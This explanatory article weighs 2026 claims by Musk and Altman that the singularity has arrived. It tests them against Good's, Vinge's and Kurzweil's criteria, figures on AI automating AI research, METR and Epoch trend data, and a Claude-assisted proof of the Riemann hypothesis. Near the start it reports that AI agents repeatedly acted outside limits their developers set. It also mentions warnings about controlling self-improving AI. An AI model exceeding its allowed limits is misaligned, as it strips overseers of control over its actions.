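Musk dropped his qualification on 22 July, when he posted "We are in the Singularity". Three days later, by Shivam's dating, Altman told the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) adds that he had been waiting for this his whole life. According to Fortune (2026), he also said that, for the first time in more than a decade, he was thinking about what would come after superintelligence. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026)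 put the claim in its headline. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted outside the limits their developers had set. These incidents helped draw attention to the claims, but they are evidence of weak control, not of runaway self-improvement.

Musk's strongest statement came on 22 November, two days after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) quotes Musk's post in its headline: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". Musk neither named a model nor gave further evidence. Ziua News' *Elon Musk ne-a urat pe X* (2026) reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned the same day that people would find it hard to control a future AI able to improve itself without constraint.

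Musk has a poor record of predicting when AI will reach human level. Electrek (2026) reports that in 2024 he predicted it would happen by 2025, and in 2025 he moved the date to 2026. Altman sells the systems he is judging. Vesti.bg treats this as a reason to ask for better evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong. Musk's November claim is harder to dismiss as advertising because he was praising a competitor's achievement.

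### What the word has to mean

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, advised readers not to take the July claims seriously. He wrote that chief executives make outlandish statements as part of the job, that Musk had been making similar claims since 2017, and that Altman's essay never defines the term. He added that nobody knows what the singularity means. This is a good reason to reject confident claims that it has arrived, but it also undermines the confident denial in his title.

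Vesti.bg suggests that Altman uses "singularity" in its broadest sense, to mean a period in which progress compounds and AI begins to help with its own development. He is right by that definition, but it is easy to meet. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and von Neumann was already discussing accelerating technology in the 1950s.

Musk's "point of no return" is a stronger claim, and no one has shown that it is true. Within the same two weeks as Altman's podcast remark, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked governments to prepare ways of slowing the most advanced AI if that became necessary, so they evidently believed that people could still slow it.

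The older definitions are easier to test, because each says what would have to happen:

| Criterion | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Altman: progress compounds and AI helps to improve AI | Met |
| Good: machines design better machines without people | Unmet, though machines do a growing part of the work |
| Growth: doubling times keep shrinking | Unproven; the pace rose around 2024 |
| Kurzweil: people have merged with machines | Unmet |
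| Vinge: machine minds surpass people in general | Partly met, most clearly in mathematics |
| Vinge: people can no longer predict the future | Unmet |

### How much of AI research machines do

Good's intelligence explosion begins when machines take over the design of machines. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says "We are not there yet" about AI systems that can design and develop their successors alone. It says this outcome is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its software, up from a few percent before February 2025.

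In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. That figure was for August, up from under 1 percent in February. The exact number deserves some caution because people supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led what. Still, rating errors alone can't easily explain such a large rise in six months.

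Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the speed of its progress that it could attribute to AI. The two findings fit together better than they seem to. Suppose that Claude did its 26 percent instantly and the other 74 percent took as long as before. Research would then go

1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast

Claude would have to take over at least half the work to double the speed of research in this way. The actual speedup could be higher, because this calculation leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead, or lower, because it assumes that Claude's own work takes no time. Either way, a company can hand over a quarter of its research without starting an intelligence explosion.

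OpenAI made a comparable announcement on 6 September. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows the field closely, joked that recursive self-improvement (RSI) seemed to have become OpenAI's "new AGI", and noted that the company used the abbreviation without explaining it. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

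Both companies were judging their own products. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and newer models may do better, but the results suggest that the difficulty has moved from carrying out experiments to choosing good ones and judging what they mean.

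The technology writer Ramez Naam made the sceptical case in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), arguing that models had made little progress on OpenAI's real research tasks even as their scores on other tests rose. One would expect this if machines were getting better at the parts of research that are easy to check but staying weak at the rest. It also agrees with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the feedback from AI to AI research was still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself.

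Axios reported in August that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up machine-learning research and "eventually" automate it. There would be little reason to found a company to automate this research if machines already did it.

The people who run this research also place the explosion in the future. In September 2026 more than twenty researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Pachocki works for Altman, whose podcast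 remark could easily lead listeners to think the explosion had already happened.

A rough calculation shows where such a date could come from. METR, which tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In February 2026 the horizon was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If it doubles every four months, it will reach about 1,500 hours, or nine months of full-time work, by June 2028. If it doubles every seven months, as it did on average between 2019 and 2025, it will reach only about 190 hours, or five weeks. The forecast depends heavily on which doubling rate continues. It also depends on whether a machine that succeeds half the time on METR's tasks, most of which a computer can score, would be much use on research that nobody can score for months.

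### Whether the doublings are getting shorter

A runaway process requires doubling times that keep shrinking, not just fast growth. One way to check for this is the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 scored 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Scores rose by roughly 9, then 12, then 16 points a year between these releases, which looks like steady acceleration.

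But these are four models from one company, chosen in hindsight. Epoch AI tracks the best score from any company. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in this score became about 90 percent faster in April 2024, at about 15 points a year. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The pace therefore changed once and has been steady for about two years.

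A steady rise on this index is equivalent to exponential growth in computing power. Doubling a model's computing power adds about 4.5 points, so a rise of 14 points a year is like doubling that power about every four months. This pace is remarkable, but it has not been increasing.

At first glance, METR's time horizons look more like an explosion. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR calculated a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. If the doubling time kept shrinking this way, the horizon would soon exceed the length of any task a person could finish in a lifetime.

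Later figures weaken this evidence. In March METR corrected its method, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since put the doubling time at about four months (120 days). This is well below the long-run average but above the January figure, so METR's record may also show a single change of pace.

METR's present tests cannot reliably measure whether growth in the horizon is still speeding up. In the spring of 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", but it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. If the horizon doubled every four months, February's 12 hours would have grown to nearly 70 by December.

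Kurzweil expected accelerating growth too, but his singularity also depends on people linking their brains to computers, and so far only a few patients with implants have done so. This is consistent with his prediction, which dates the singularity to 2045. Altman wrote in his essay that people and machines would also merge slowly. One could argue, as Butler did in 1865, that people merge with every tool they come to depend on, but by that definition the merger began with the first tools and is not evidence that the singularity has begun by 2026.

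### Superhuman mathematics

Vinge's central criterion was a mind greater than any human's. Machines came closest to meeting it in mathematics, and the Riemann hypothesis is the best example. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some simple ones, all lie on a single line. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof.

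Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced his proof on 20 November 2026. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, rather than writing it out for people to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the basic axioms of logic. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one would probably not appear in the others. Lean also works very differently from Claude, a language model, because it applies fixed rules rather than relying on statistics.

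A computer can confirm every step of a proof of the wrong theorem, so someone must also check that the code states the hypothesis correctly. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that both the organisation behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains a library of formal mathematics, certified the statement and the proof within a day. Their certificate covers the original hypothesis, but Alpöge says his argument also proves a much broader version, on which many other results depend.

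The Clay Institute has not decided whether to pay the prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president says the rules predate AI. The delay is about who deserves the prize and how mathematicians come to accept a result, not any particular doubt about the proof.

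Other results from 2026 call for more caution. In September OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts from the same model. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. The certified Riemann proof is therefore much stronger evidence of superhuman ability than the number of manuscripts.

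Alpöge says that he steered the research towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. "This time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote. Their work resembles that of the teams of people and computers that Vinge hoped for in 1993, except that Alpöge could no longer keep up with Claude.

Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, replied to Musk's post that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He is right that superintelligence means surpassing people in practically every field. The rejected research papers are a better counterexample than driving, because that work required no physical skill. Good wrote only about intellectual activities, so a defender of Musk could reply to LeCun that a mind far above ours might still be physically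 clumsy. As Ziua News also argues, even an extraordinary proof would show neither general superintelligence nor an ability to improve without limit.

The proof does give some support to Vinge's expectation that superhuman minds would bring progress people could check or use but not understand. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said he was "super excited" by the result but found it slightly unsatisfying, and noted that no human yet fully understands it.

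In 1998 Robin Hanson replied to Vinge that people could learn whatever new concepts a greater mind required, and events in the weeks after the announcement also gave him some support. On 25 November researchers at Anthropic released a 76,000-line version of the proof, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has written an outline of the shorter proof and a longer guide to the original. If other mathematicians can master the proof with this material, the barrier was mostly length, but if they still can't follow it after several years, Vinge's position will be the stronger one.

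### Forecasts and Vinge's window

If nobody could see past the present, forecasts ought to be failing. They certainly disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, and Metaculus is a website on which volunteers make forecasts and build up a record of accuracy. Their dates are decades apart, partly because they are forecasting different events:

| Source | Event | Forecast |
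|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% chance by 2047 |
| FRI experts, spring 2026 | AI better than nearly all professionals at mainly non-physical work | Median of 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |

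Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that some experts thought superintelligence was possible as early as 2027. Vesti.bg notes that the date in the 2023 survey was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. FRI thinks, based on recent test results, that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

These are ordinary failures of prediction. Many experts have set their dates too late, and Musk has set his too early. The experts at the 1992 workshop disagreed about the brain's computing power by a factor of millions, and no superhuman mind caused that disagreement. Vinge meant that people would be unable to foresee events because greater minds had begun to drive them. So far, people have predicted the broad direction fairly well. In June 2025 Altman expected systems that could produce new insights in 2026, and the Riemann proof is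 a very good example. The Epoch index has also followed a nearly straight line for two years.

In 1993, Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and 2030 is four years away. If Clark's estimate is about right, machines will probably be designing their own successors by then. The Metaculus date for general AI is about two years past Vinge's limit, and FRI's is twenty years past it. His 25-year range was wide, but his forecast is still plausible and has done better than most predictions about AI from that time.

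Vinge's other prediction, that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023, is harder to judge. He was right if researchers can create it by enlarging and refining the kinds of neural network they already had in 2023, and wrong if they need some further discovery. Even if he was right, nobody could have known it that year.
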